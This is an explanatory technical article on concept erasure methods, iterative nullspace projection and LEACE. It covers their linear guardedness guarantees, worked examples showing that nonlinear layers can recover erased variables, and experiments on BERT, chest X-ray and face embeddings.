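# Why guarding an encoded variable does not disable a computation that uses it

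## What do iterative nullspace projection and LEACE guarantee?

Concept erasure methods edit a neural network's internal vectors so that simple predictors can no longer read a chosen attribute from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes or the part of speech of a word. Researchers use these methods for fairness, for instance to keep a hiring classifier from drawing on gender, and for interpretability, where they delete an attribute and watch how the network's output changes. The two best known are iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from 2023. Both aim for a similar condition, in which no linear predictor can guess the attribute better than is possible without the vectors.

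That condition does not imply the much stronger claim that the network can no longer do whatever it used the attribute for.

### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and sums them using weights set during training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list on. These intermediate lists, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

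The nonlinear function lets a stack of layers compute things that no single linear map can. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a hundred layers would be equivalent to a single linear map, because applying one linear map after another gives a linear map.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector. Every layer then applies attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Each of these steps computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running total at a position is called the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage,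 Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, a linear map turns the total into a score for each possible next token.

Researchers usually use a linear probe to find out what activations encode. They run thousands of inputs through the network, record the activations at one layer, label each input with the attribute of interest, and fit a linear predictor, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If the probe labels new inputs much more accurately than always guessing the most common label would, then the activations encode the attribute in a linearly readable form. But the probe is not part of the network, so its success does not show whether any later layer uses the attribute.

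### Variables, computations and capabilities

Suppose a network that adds two-digit numbers is given 47 + 38. The units add up to 15, so the carry is 1. The carry is a *variable* (written Z from here on), a labelled property of the input or of an intermediate result that the activations may or may not encode. The *computation* is the sequence of operations by which the weights turn the digits into the answer, perhaps adding the units, comparing the result with ten and adding the carry to the tens. The *capability* is reliable performance on sums in general, including pairs of numbers not seen in training. It is a property of the whole map from inputs to outputs, and two networks with the same capability may use quite different computations.

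INLP and LEACE operate on variables. They insert a function, the eraser, at some point in the network to change the activations that pass through it. The upstream weights that produced the carry and the downstream weights that used it remain in place. A probe cannot show whether the downstream weights can still perform their computation on the edited activations.

### Iterative nullspace projection

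In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) described their goal as guarding a variable Z. A set of vectors guards Z against a family of classifiers if no classifier in the family can predict Z from them more accurately than always guessing the majority class. The vectors guard Z linearly if this holds for the family of all linear classifiers.

Their algorithm begins by training an ordinary linear classifier to predict Z. For an attribute with two values the classifier comes down to a single weight vector w and a threshold, and its verdict on an activation x depends only on the dot product w·x. The vectors for which this product is zero make up the classifier's nullspace. The algorithm then projects every activation onto the nullspace by subtracting the part that lies along w:

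Px = x − (w·x / w·w) w

With w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the dot product w·x is 10 and w·w is 25. The projection subtracts 10/25 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6) from x and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The classifier's score for the new vector is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. Every other projected vector also scores 0, so this particular classifier is now useless.

A different classifier may still predict the attribute, because several directions can each carry part of the signal. So the algorithm trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, projects onto its nullspace too, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the majority class. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the successive weight vectors are orthogonal. The rounds therefore combine into one projection, which removes at most one dimension per round from the activations when the attribute has two values.

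Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) was tested on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors computed from which words occur near which others. The training data were the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" on the line between "he" and "she", the 7,500 furthest towards "she", and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Learning the directions from data lowered accuracy more than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4%, while projecting out ten hand-picked directions, from pairs such as "mother" and "father", reduced it only to 80.7%.

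On the same vectors, after all 35 rounds, a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected this, since the method targets only linear classifiers. They also report that another nonlinear predictor, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance, so how much can be recovered depends a good deal on the nonlinear predictor used. The procedure also changed the arrangement of the words less than one might expect from the 49.3%. For each profession on a list, they counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours had originally leaned male or female. The correlation between this count and the profession's own original lean was 0.852 before the procedure and 0.734 after it.

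In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the gender experiments with a single projection instead of thirty-five rounds, removing the direction between the average male vector and the average female one. This gave comparable linear guarding and changed the rest of the space less, with randomly chosen words keeping more of their old neighbours.

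### The LEACE theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) explains why one projection is enough. It defines guarding in terms of loss rather than accuracy. A linear predictor outputs b + Ax, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a constant. A loss measures how bad a prediction is, and it is convex if the loss of an average of predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, are both convex. The activations X linearly guard Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of Z from X achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

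They proved that three statements are equivalent, provided every class has nonzero probability:

- X linearly guards Z.
- Every class has the same mean activation: E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for each class i.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every class label.

That equal means are sufficient follows in one line from Jensen's inequality, by which the expected value of a convex function is at least the function's value at the expected input. Apply this inside each class, then use the assumption that the class means are equal:

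E[ L(b + AX, Z) ] ≥ E[ L(b + A·E[X | Z], Z) ] = E[ L(b + A·E[X], Z) ]

The expression on the right is the loss of a constant predictor that outputs b + A·E[X] for every input. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well. Intuitively, replacing each activation with its class mean never increases a linear predictor's loss. When all the class means are equal, this replacement makes the predictor's output the same for every class.

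The converse can be proved with cross-entropy loss alone. With two classes, suppose we start from the best constant predictor, which outputs the base rate of class 1, and add a small weight vector w. To first order, the loss changes by −w·Cov(X, Z). If the covariance is not zero, a small w in its direction lowers the loss, so the constant was not the best linear predictor. Since Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]), the covariances are zero exactly when each class mean equals the overall mean.

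A method therefore only has to make the class means equal to guard the variable against every possible linear probe, including those nobody has trained.

### The formula, and four points on a plane

Many functions make the class means equal. The one that Belrose and colleagues derived is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

It is easiest to read from right to left. Subtract the mean. Multiply by W, the whitening matrix, which stretches and turns the data until every direction has variance one and no two directions correlate. Apply P, the orthogonal projection that keeps only the directions in which the whitened data covary with Z. Undo the whitening with W⁺. What comes out is the part of x that linear predictors could use to guess Z, together with whatever moves along with it, and the last step subtracts that from the original x. When Z has two values, and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations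 is invertible, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − k(x)·c, with k(x) = cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X]) / cᵀΣ⁻¹c

where c is the vector of covariances between the activations and Z.

An example from the appendix of *LEACE* illustrates the formula. The first coordinate of the activation and Z are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The second coordinate is their sum, which gives four equally likely points.

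| Z | Activation | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Before editing, a probe can recover Z exactly by subtracting the first coordinate from the second. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and c is (0, 1). The coordinates have variances 1 and 2 and covariance 1, so the formula gives k(x) = x₂ − x₁, which equals Z. LEACE therefore subtracts Z from the second coordinate, leaving a copy of the first coordinate there. The orthogonal projection used by earlier methods sets the second coordinate to zero, which removes the copy as well as Z. Both edits move the class means to (0, 0). The points move an average squared distance of 1 under LEACE and 2 under the orthogonal projection.

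In this example the two classes end up on the same points, so no predictor, linear or nonlinear, could tell them apart. That happens because the dataset is very small; the theorem requires only that the class means be equal.

### What the guarantee is relative to

The restriction to convex losses matters, as a small example shows. Suppose the activation is a single number. In class 1 it equals −1 three quarters of the time and 3 the rest of the time. In class 0 it equals 1 three quarters of the time and −3 the rest of the time. Both classes average zero, so the activation linearly guards Z, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns to predict a constant. Yet the rule "class 1 if the number is negative" is right for three quarters of each class. Accuracy is not a convex loss, and a threshold can exploit a difference in shape between two distributions with the same mean. *Erasing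 the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. Even when the class means are equal, some linear scores can rank better than chance. A probe trained to the optimum with a strictly convex loss, such as logistic loss, does score at chance on the data used to fit it. A probe can therefore have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 while another linear score on the same data ranks better.

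An eraser is computed from estimated means and covariances. As He and colleagues note, its guarantee is therefore exact on the sample that supplied the estimates but does not automatically carry over to new inputs. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines guarding on a finite dataset separately from guarding in the population, and leaves precise bounds on the finite case to later work. The theorem does not apply if the inputs come from a different distribution, such as legal contracts instead of news stories.

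Even on the data used to fit the erasure, the guarantee is an average over the whole dataset, and it can fail within subgroups. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. Let one activation be 1 for a nurse and 0 for a surgeon, minus 0.6 if the person is a woman. The women average 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.2, and the men average 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The means are equal, so the activation linearly guards gender. Among the nurses, however, every woman has an activation of 0.4 and every man has an activation of 1, so the activation separates them perfectly by gender.

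Ravfogel and colleagues were aware of this problem and, in their classification experiments, trained each round's classifier on members of a single profession. He and colleagues have since proved that whenever the attribute and the task label (here, profession) are associated, no edited activations can linearly guard the attribute both over the whole dataset and within each task label while still carrying any linear signal about the task. They found the same problem in hospital chest X-rays, where having a chest tube is associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. After LEACE erased chest-tube status from the vectors computed from the images, predictors could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

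An eraser also equalizes the means only for the classes labelled in Z. Belrose and colleagues, for example, erased 18 coarse part-of-speech tags from language models. This makes the means for nouns and verbs equal, but past-tense verbs can still differ from present-tense verbs because the tags don't mark tense.

Finally, the guarantee covers activations at one place in one version of the network. An edit at one layer changes what every later layer receives, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited network may fail when they all run together. To erase a variable at every layer, Belrose and colleagues therefore fit the erasers one after another, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Further training can also undo the erasure. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) describes an encoder that keeps training while its eraser stays frozen.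 The encoder can learn to store private information in directions the eraser does not touch, which leaves the guarantee "intact geometrically but vacuous operationally". The paper's remedy is to refit the eraser every five passes through the data.

### An edit designed to be small

Replacing every activation with zeros would guard Z perfectly but would also wreck the network. Unlike other erasers, LEACE is the affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that guards Z while moving the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. Belrose and colleagues proved that the same map is best under every distance defined by an inner product, so the choice of map does not depend on how much weight each coordinate is given.

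LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased the 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE is also connected to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations during use. The standard way to remove a behaviour is to project out the difference between the mean activation with the behaviour and the mean without it. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have mean zero and are already white.

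LEACE minimises total distortion, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular other task will be unaffected, because the direction it erases may overlap with one the network uses for another feature. In the simplest case, worked out in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), orthogonally removing one of two unit directions with dot product ρ leaves the other with a squared length of 1 − ρ², which is 0.64 at ρ = 0.6. An oblique map can preserve the second direction in full, but it must then amplify some other direction, and the amplification grows as the two directions become more closely aligned.

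LEACE is meant to remove one linearly readable attribute while keeping the network working. Disabling a skill is nearly the opposite goal, and LEACE is designed to disturb as little as possible of what the skill might depend on.

An experiment by Belrose and colleagues shows LEACE working as intended. BERT turns short web biographies, each labelled with a profession and a binary gender, into vectors, and a linear classifier predicts the profession from each vector. Bias is measured by the gap in true positive rates, which for surgeons is the difference between the share of female surgeons and the share of male surgeons that the classifier labels as surgeons. The gaps are combined by taking their root mean square over all professions. Erasing gender from BERT's last layer lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the combined gap from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap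 and its proportion of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. In a similar test of INLP by Ravfogel and colleagues, using 300 classifiers, accuracy on BERT vectors fell from 80.9% to 75.2% and the gap from 0.184 to 0.095. The set-ups are not identical, but LEACE lost less accuracy and removed only one dimension.

In the same experiment, Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors. Accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, about four fifths of its original size. The eraser had not changed, and gender was still linearly guarded on the data used to fit it. The case of the nurses and surgeons above suggests why. Guarding equalises the average scores of men and women over the whole dataset, whereas the gap compares men and women within each profession. The guarantee does not cover differences within a profession, and refitting one linear layer was enough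 to recover them.

### From a guarded variable to an unused one

Belrose and colleagues begin their paper by arguing that a model can use Z only if its activations carry information about Z. They infer that if no predictor in some family V beats a constant at guessing Z, the model cannot use Z, at least if V is "expressive enough relative to" the model.

The guarantee depends on which functions V contains. If V contained every possible function, guarding Z against V would make the activations statistically independent of Z. By the data-processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so anything the later layers computed from those activations would also be independent of Z.

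For a linear family, the argument fails at this step. The relevant quantity is V-information, the part that predictors in V can extract, rather than ordinary information, and Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell point out that the data-processing inequality does not generally hold for it. Processing can make a variable *more* available to a linear predictor. In the lopsided example from earlier, suppose a unit takes the single number as input and outputs 1 when it is negative and 0 otherwise. The output averages 0.75 in class 1 and 0.25 in class 0. Because these means differ, a linear probe can extract information about the class from the output, although no linear probe trained with a convex loss could extract any from the input.

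There is a setting in which the linear family comes close to matching the model. If the eraser sits directly before the network's final linear layer, the scores that come out are themselves linear in the erased activations, and their averages agree across the classes of Z. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP in this position when they built fairer classifiers. (Picking the highest of several scores is already a nonlinear step, so the match is imperfect even there.)

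Belrose and colleagues also wanted to erase variables from deep networks. Interpretability research had found that networks can usefully be described as encoding features in linear subspaces, which suggested to them that nonlinear erasure might not be necessary. That is a reasonable guess about how trained networks tend to store information, but it is not part of the theorem, and they wrote that much work remained to validate concept scrubbing. If the eraser sits after layer 10 of a 30-layer transformer, the "model" in the proviso is the remaining twenty layers of attention and MLPs, and linear predictors are a very small part of what those layers can compute.

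## Can later layers use a variable that no linear probe can find?

A single nonlinear layer after the eraser can turn a linearly guarded variable back into one that a linear probe can recover perfectly. Examples with just one or two numbers show this.

### A variable stored in a magnitude

Suppose Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the activation is a single number x. When Z = 0, x is 0. When Z = 1, x is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Both classes have mean zero, so x linearly guards Z. LEACE would leave x unchanged because x and Z have zero covariance.

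Now let the next layer have two ReLU units, one with input x and the other with input −x, and add their outputs:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| = Z

| Z | x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A linear probe fails on x because the positive and negative values cancel in the class average. Each ReLU unit sets the values of one sign to zero, so its outputs cannot cancel. The layer adds the sum of these outputs to the residual stream, where any later layer can read Z with a single weight.

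### A variable the network has not computed yet

A variable can also be guarded in a network that nobody has edited. In the network that adds 47 and 38, let Z be 1 if the sum is odd. A sum is odd exactly when one number is odd and the other is even, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). Suppose the activations have a coordinate for each number, x₁ and x₂, equal to +1 if the number is odd and −1 if it is even. Suppose also that all four combinations are equally likely.

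When Z = 1, the activations are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with mean (0, 0). When Z = 0, they are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), also with mean (0, 0). So the activations linearly guard Z, although they determine it completely. The next layer can compute it from |x₁ + x₂|, which is 0 when the coordinates differ and 2 when they agree:

Z = 1 − |x₁ + x₂| / 2

This takes two ReLU units, as before. For 47 and 38, the coordinates are +1 and −1, so Z = 1, which is correct because their sum, 85, is odd.

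The probe fails here because the network has the information needed to compute Z but has not yet combined it. The probe would also perform at chance if an eraser had destroyed Z, so its accuracy can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

More generally, if the activation vector x has different distributions in the two classes, then some ReLU unit, ReLU(w·x + b), has a different average output in each, and a linear probe on that unit beats a constant guess. To see why, suppose every such unit, for any weights w and any constant b, had the same average output in both classes. The rate at which this average grows with b is the probability that w·x exceeds −b, so w·x would have the same distribution in both classes for every w. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, x would then have the same distribution in both classes too. One unit may give only a weak signal, and recovering the variable exactly may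 take many.

### A threshold that is right nine times in ten

The lopsided example in the previous section, where a threshold was right three quarters of the time, can be made more extreme. When Z = 0, let x be +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. When Z = 1, reverse the signs. Both means are 0, so x linearly guards Z for every convex loss. Yet the rule "Z = 1 if x is negative" is right 90% of the time. If we make the rare value rarer and proportionally larger, the means stay equal and the accuracy can get as close to 100% as we like.

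A probe trained with a convex loss cannot benefit from this. If it gives x a small negative weight, 90% of the points move slightly towards the correct answer, and the other 10% move nine times as far towards the wrong one. To first order, these effects on the loss cancel, and because the loss is convex, any remaining difference increases it, so the best weight for x is zero.

A later layer does not have this difficulty, because it can cap the large values. The combination

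½ [ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−1 − x)]

equals 1 at both −9 and −1, and 0 at both 1 and 9. Its average is 0.9 when Z = 1 and 0.1 when Z = 0, so a linear probe can now read Z with 90% accuracy.

The example may seem to contradict *LEACE*, which lists a further condition equivalent to linear guardedness: every linear classifier exhibits statistical parity with respect to Z. In discussions of fairness, parity usually means that a classifier makes a positive decision equally often in every group. The threshold rule clearly violates that, since it outputs "1" for 90% of one class and 10% of the other. But Appendix C of the paper defines parity by the average of a function f:

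E[f(X) | Z = z] = E[f(X)] for every z

The theorem applies to the raw score b + Wx, before any threshold. In the example, the average score is b in both classes, as the theorem requires. The share of scores above a cut-off can still differ between the classes, because equal averages do not determine it.

In their paper on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues give a separate definition based on accuracy, in which no linear classifier may beat the majority guess by ε or more. When the two classes are equally common, this condition does constrain decisions. For any binary linear classifier, the absolute differences between the classes in how often it makes each decision add up to at most 4ε. In the example, the best linear rule beats the majority guess by 0.4, and the total is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, equal to the bound.

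Their motivating illustration is a model that gives every correct label a probability barely above one half, so its accuracy is perfect but its loss is close to that of a constant guess. This illustration doesn't quite work, because scaling up the model's weights would drive its loss towards zero, so the data are not guarded. The example with the numbers +1 and −9 shows the same thing with guarded data.

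### Why processing can make information usable

In each of these examples, a layer increases the V-information about Z, although the data-processing inequality rules out any increase in ordinary (Shannon) information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formally defines V-information.

Let V be a family of predictors, each of which turns an activation into a probability for every value of Z. Write H_V(Z | X) for the lowest cross-entropy loss that any predictor in V achieves, and H_V(Z) for the lowest loss when the predictor has to ignore X. V-information is the difference:

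I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

V-information is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is never negative, because the definition requires that predictors in V be able to ignore their input. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only log-linear classifiers, which compute linear scores and convert them into probabilities, V-information is zero exactly when the class means are equal, which is the condition for linear guardedness.

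Suppose a layer turns X into t(X), and a predictor g guesses Z from t(X). Applying t and then g to X gives the same guess. If the predictor family V contains every function, it contains this two-step predictor, so X is at least as useful as t(X), as the data-processing inequality states. A restricted V may not contain the two-step predictor. If t and g are both linear, the two-step predictor is also linear, so a linear layer can never make a guarded variable readable by a linear probe. But a linear g applied to |x| is not a linear function of x, so the argument no longer applies.

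Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But a reader who cannot break the cipher can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted. They regard the failure of the inequality as a merit of the definition, since deep networks are trained to turn pixels into features that a simple classifier can read.

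Processing can destroy Shannon information while increasing usable information. In the threshold example, each of the four values −9, −1, 1 and 9 occurs in only one class, so x determines Z.

| Input to the predictor | Shannon information about Z | Linear V-information about Z |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| sign of x | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

Taking the sign throws away nearly half of the information, yet a linear probe can use all of what is left.

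### When only a classifier follows the eraser

Even without a hidden layer, a classifier can supply the nonlinearity by choosing a label. Ravfogel and colleagues considered vectors in which gender had been guarded, so that no linear predictor could find it. They asked whether a linear classifier trained on those vectors for another task could still reveal gender through its predicted labels alone.

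For two labels and a binary gender, they proved that the labels do not leak gender if the predictors' probabilities are rounded to two values, one for probabilities of at least one half and the other for those below. If predictors in this family can extract less than ε of information about gender from the vectors, they can also extract less than ε from the labels. The proof restores the argument for the data-processing inequality by showing that a two-label classifier followed by a rounded predictor is still in the family. The classifier divides the space with a single flat boundary, and the rounded predictor applied to its output divides the space along the same boundary.

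Rounding changes whether x counts as guarded in the threshold example. For ordinary log-linear classifiers, x linearly guards Z, even though the binary label "x is negative" carries 0.53 bits about Z. With rounding, x would not count as guarded, because a rounded predictor is no more confident at −9 than at −1 and so incurs no extra penalty for the rare large values. LEACE therefore does not establish the condition that the theorem assumes.

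When a classifier has more than two labels, its predicted labels can reveal Z even if its input vectors are guarded. The counterexample uses the XOR arrangement again, with one cluster of points in each quadrant of a plane and the same value of Z in diagonally opposite clusters. Let a classifier have four outputs with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The point (1, 1) receives scores of 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier picks its quadrant, and it does the same for the other three clusters. The scores are linear in the activations, and each has the same average for both values of Z. However, the chosen label identifies the quadrant and therefore Z. A second linear classifier can recover Z from the labels by assigning those of opposite quadrants to the same class.

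Ravfogel and colleagues generalised this to any arrangement in which flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of Z. Their result corrects earlier work, including the 2020 INLP paper, which implied that a language model's final layer could not recover a linearly erased variable because that layer is linear.

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested real vectors, which BERT computed from short biographies. They guarded gender with RLACE, which trains a linear predictor and a projection against each other until the predictor fails. Afterwards, linear classifiers predicted gender with an accuracy at most 2% above that of always guessing the more common gender. To recover gender, they then trained two classifiers in sequence. The first assigned each vector one of k labels, for values of k from 2 to 64, and the second predicted gender from the label alone.

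With 4 to 8 labels, the pair recovered almost all the information about gender. The pair amounts to a network with one hidden layer of 4 to 8 units, whereas the MLPs inside BERT have thousands. Some gender information also leaked with two labels, which the paper attributes to RLACE not generalising perfectly to new biographies.

These labels came from training to recover gender and did not correspond to professions. When Ravfogel and colleagues instead trained ordinary two-label classifiers to distinguish pairs of professions, the predictions leaked much less about gender. The experiment therefore shows that a very small nonlinear layer can extract gender from a real model's guarded vectors, but not that a frozen model's own weights do so.

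### Conditional leakage

Many skills need a variable only in certain contexts. For instance, present-tense English verbs mark whether the subject is plural ("she walks", "they walk"), but past-tense verbs usually don't. A variable that is guarded on average over all text can stay readable within each context, as with the nurses and surgeons earlier.

In the simplest case, Z and a context C are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the activation is x = Z·C. For either value of Z, x averages zero. But x equals Z when C = +1 and −Z when C = −1, so a linear probe can recover Z perfectly within either context. If C is available as another coordinate, the single unit ReLU(x + C − 1) outputs 1 when C and Z are both +1, and 0 otherwise. Its output depends on Z in only one context, as a context-dependent skill requires.

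In this example, x alone is statistically independent of Z, so even a nonlinear probe could not recover Z without C. He and colleagues use an equivalent example to point out that an eraser that makes the activations fully independent of Z can still leave Z recoverable by anyone who knows the context.

LEACE can itself produce this pattern. Suppose a network handles English and French equally often, and singular and plural subjects are equally common in each language. The network stores the subject's number, Z = +1 for plural and −1 for singular, in different coordinates for the two languages.

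| Text | Activation before LEACE | Activation after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| English | Z·(1, 0) | Z·(½, −½) |
| French | Z·(0, 1) | Z·(−½, ½) |

Over all the text, the covariance with Z points along (1, 1), and LEACE removes that direction. The remaining signal has opposite signs in the two languages and cancels in the average, so the activations linearly guard Z. But within French, the second coordinate still indicates whether the subject is singular or plural, at half its former strength. A later unit that used this coordinate only for French verbs would still receive the correct sign.

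He and colleagues proved a general version. For a variable with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction. If the variable's signal points in different directions in two contexts, removing one direction leaves a linear signal in at least one of them. This holds even when the variable and the context are independent, as number and language are here.

### The evidence from shared embeddings

He and colleagues measured how much of this occurs in practice, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. In their scenario, a hospital shares vectors instead of images so that others can build detectors for pneumothorax (collapsed lung), but it wants to hide chest tubes, which would reveal past treatment. A pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without a tube.

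They fitted LEACE on one group of patients, trained attackers to detect tubes on a second group, and tested them on a third. The attackers were a linear classifier and an MLP with two hidden layers. To separate leakage from what the diagnosis already gives away, He and colleagues computed the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, among patients with the same diagnosis. For vectors from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, the results were:

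| Test for chest tubes | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two attackers, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Better of the two attackers, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Linear attacker, same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 |

The erased vectors still add information beyond the diagnosis, since the attackers scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. Two common checks would have missed this. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem requires. Over all patients, the attackers scored 0.804, which is below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone and so makes the vectors appear to add nothing.

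Most of that leakage was nonlinear. The linear attacker kept only about a third of its advantage over chance, and some of that was due to estimation error on new patients. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors they released, the linear attacker's AUROC fell to 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one, while the MLP still reached 0.740 overall. The linear leakage predicted by their theorem was therefore present but small. The X-ray evidence also comes from a single pair of labels, and each test group contained only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax.

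A larger experiment used photographs of faces, vectors from four image networks, and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the variable to erase. After LEACE, a linear attacker without the task label averaged 0.538 to 0.554 across the four networks, and an MLP averaged 0.863 to 0.903. Among images with the same task label, the better attacker averaged 0.860 to 0.900, keeping 91.5% to 97.3% of its original advantage over chance. Here too, the task label helped linear attackers only a little. For CLIP, one of the four networks, a linear attacker given the label reached 0.579, or 0.619 on the third of pairs with the most strongly associated attributes.

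He and colleagues also built a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each task label instead of over the whole dataset. On the X-rays, the better attacker still reached 0.767 among patients with the same diagnosis, so equalising the means within each label did little against nonlinear attackers. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, likewise add nonlinear probes and probes that receive a true label as extra input to the usual linear test of an eraser.

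In the X-ray experiment, erasing the tube also made pneumothorax harder to detect. Because the two are so strongly associated, LEACE removed much of the linear signal for the diagnosis along with the tube. The AUROC of a linear detector trained on the vectors fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but the AUROC of a detector with one hidden layer fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

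## What happens to a working language model when a variable is erased from it?

He and colleagues trained their attackers on the erased vectors, so the attackers could adapt to whatever signal remained. The later layers of a working language model, by contrast, were trained only on unedited activations, so they may not respond to a leftover signal even if it determines the variable completely. To find out, researchers erase a variable partway through a running model and measure how well the model still predicts words.

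### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the standard version of this experiment in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at the task. They ran a text through the network up to a chosen layer, applied INLP to the activations there, and ran the remaining layers on the edited activations without changing their weights. Then they compared the model's predictions with its original ones.

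Almost any edit can do some harm, so the procedure includes two controls. In the first, Elazar and colleagues remove the same number of randomly chosen directions, and count the property as used only if erasing it does more damage than removing the random directions. The second is needed because INLP may also remove other properties correlated with the target. They attach the correct ("gold") label to every erased vector, as 32 extra numbers, and train the output layer to use it. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the drop.

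The experiments used BERT-base, which has twelve layers and represents each token by 768 numbers. In the main experiment, each property was erased after the last layer, so the only remaining step was the linear map from activations to word scores. BERT's input was the whole sentence, including the word it had to output, and it got 94% of words right before any edit.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy (majority guess) | Directions removed | Word prediction after INLP | After random erasure | After INLP, with gold labels |
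|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

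Dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, and named-entity labels mark the names of people, places and so on.

A probe detected with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, yet erasing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was close to zero, but six properties are too few to rule out a relationship. The sizes of the effects are also hard to compare, because the number of directions INLP removed ranged from 22 to 738.

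In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) provide firmer evidence that networks encode properties they do not need. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present tense in other sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, about as well as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the starting vectors were random, the probe's accuracy was only 60% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

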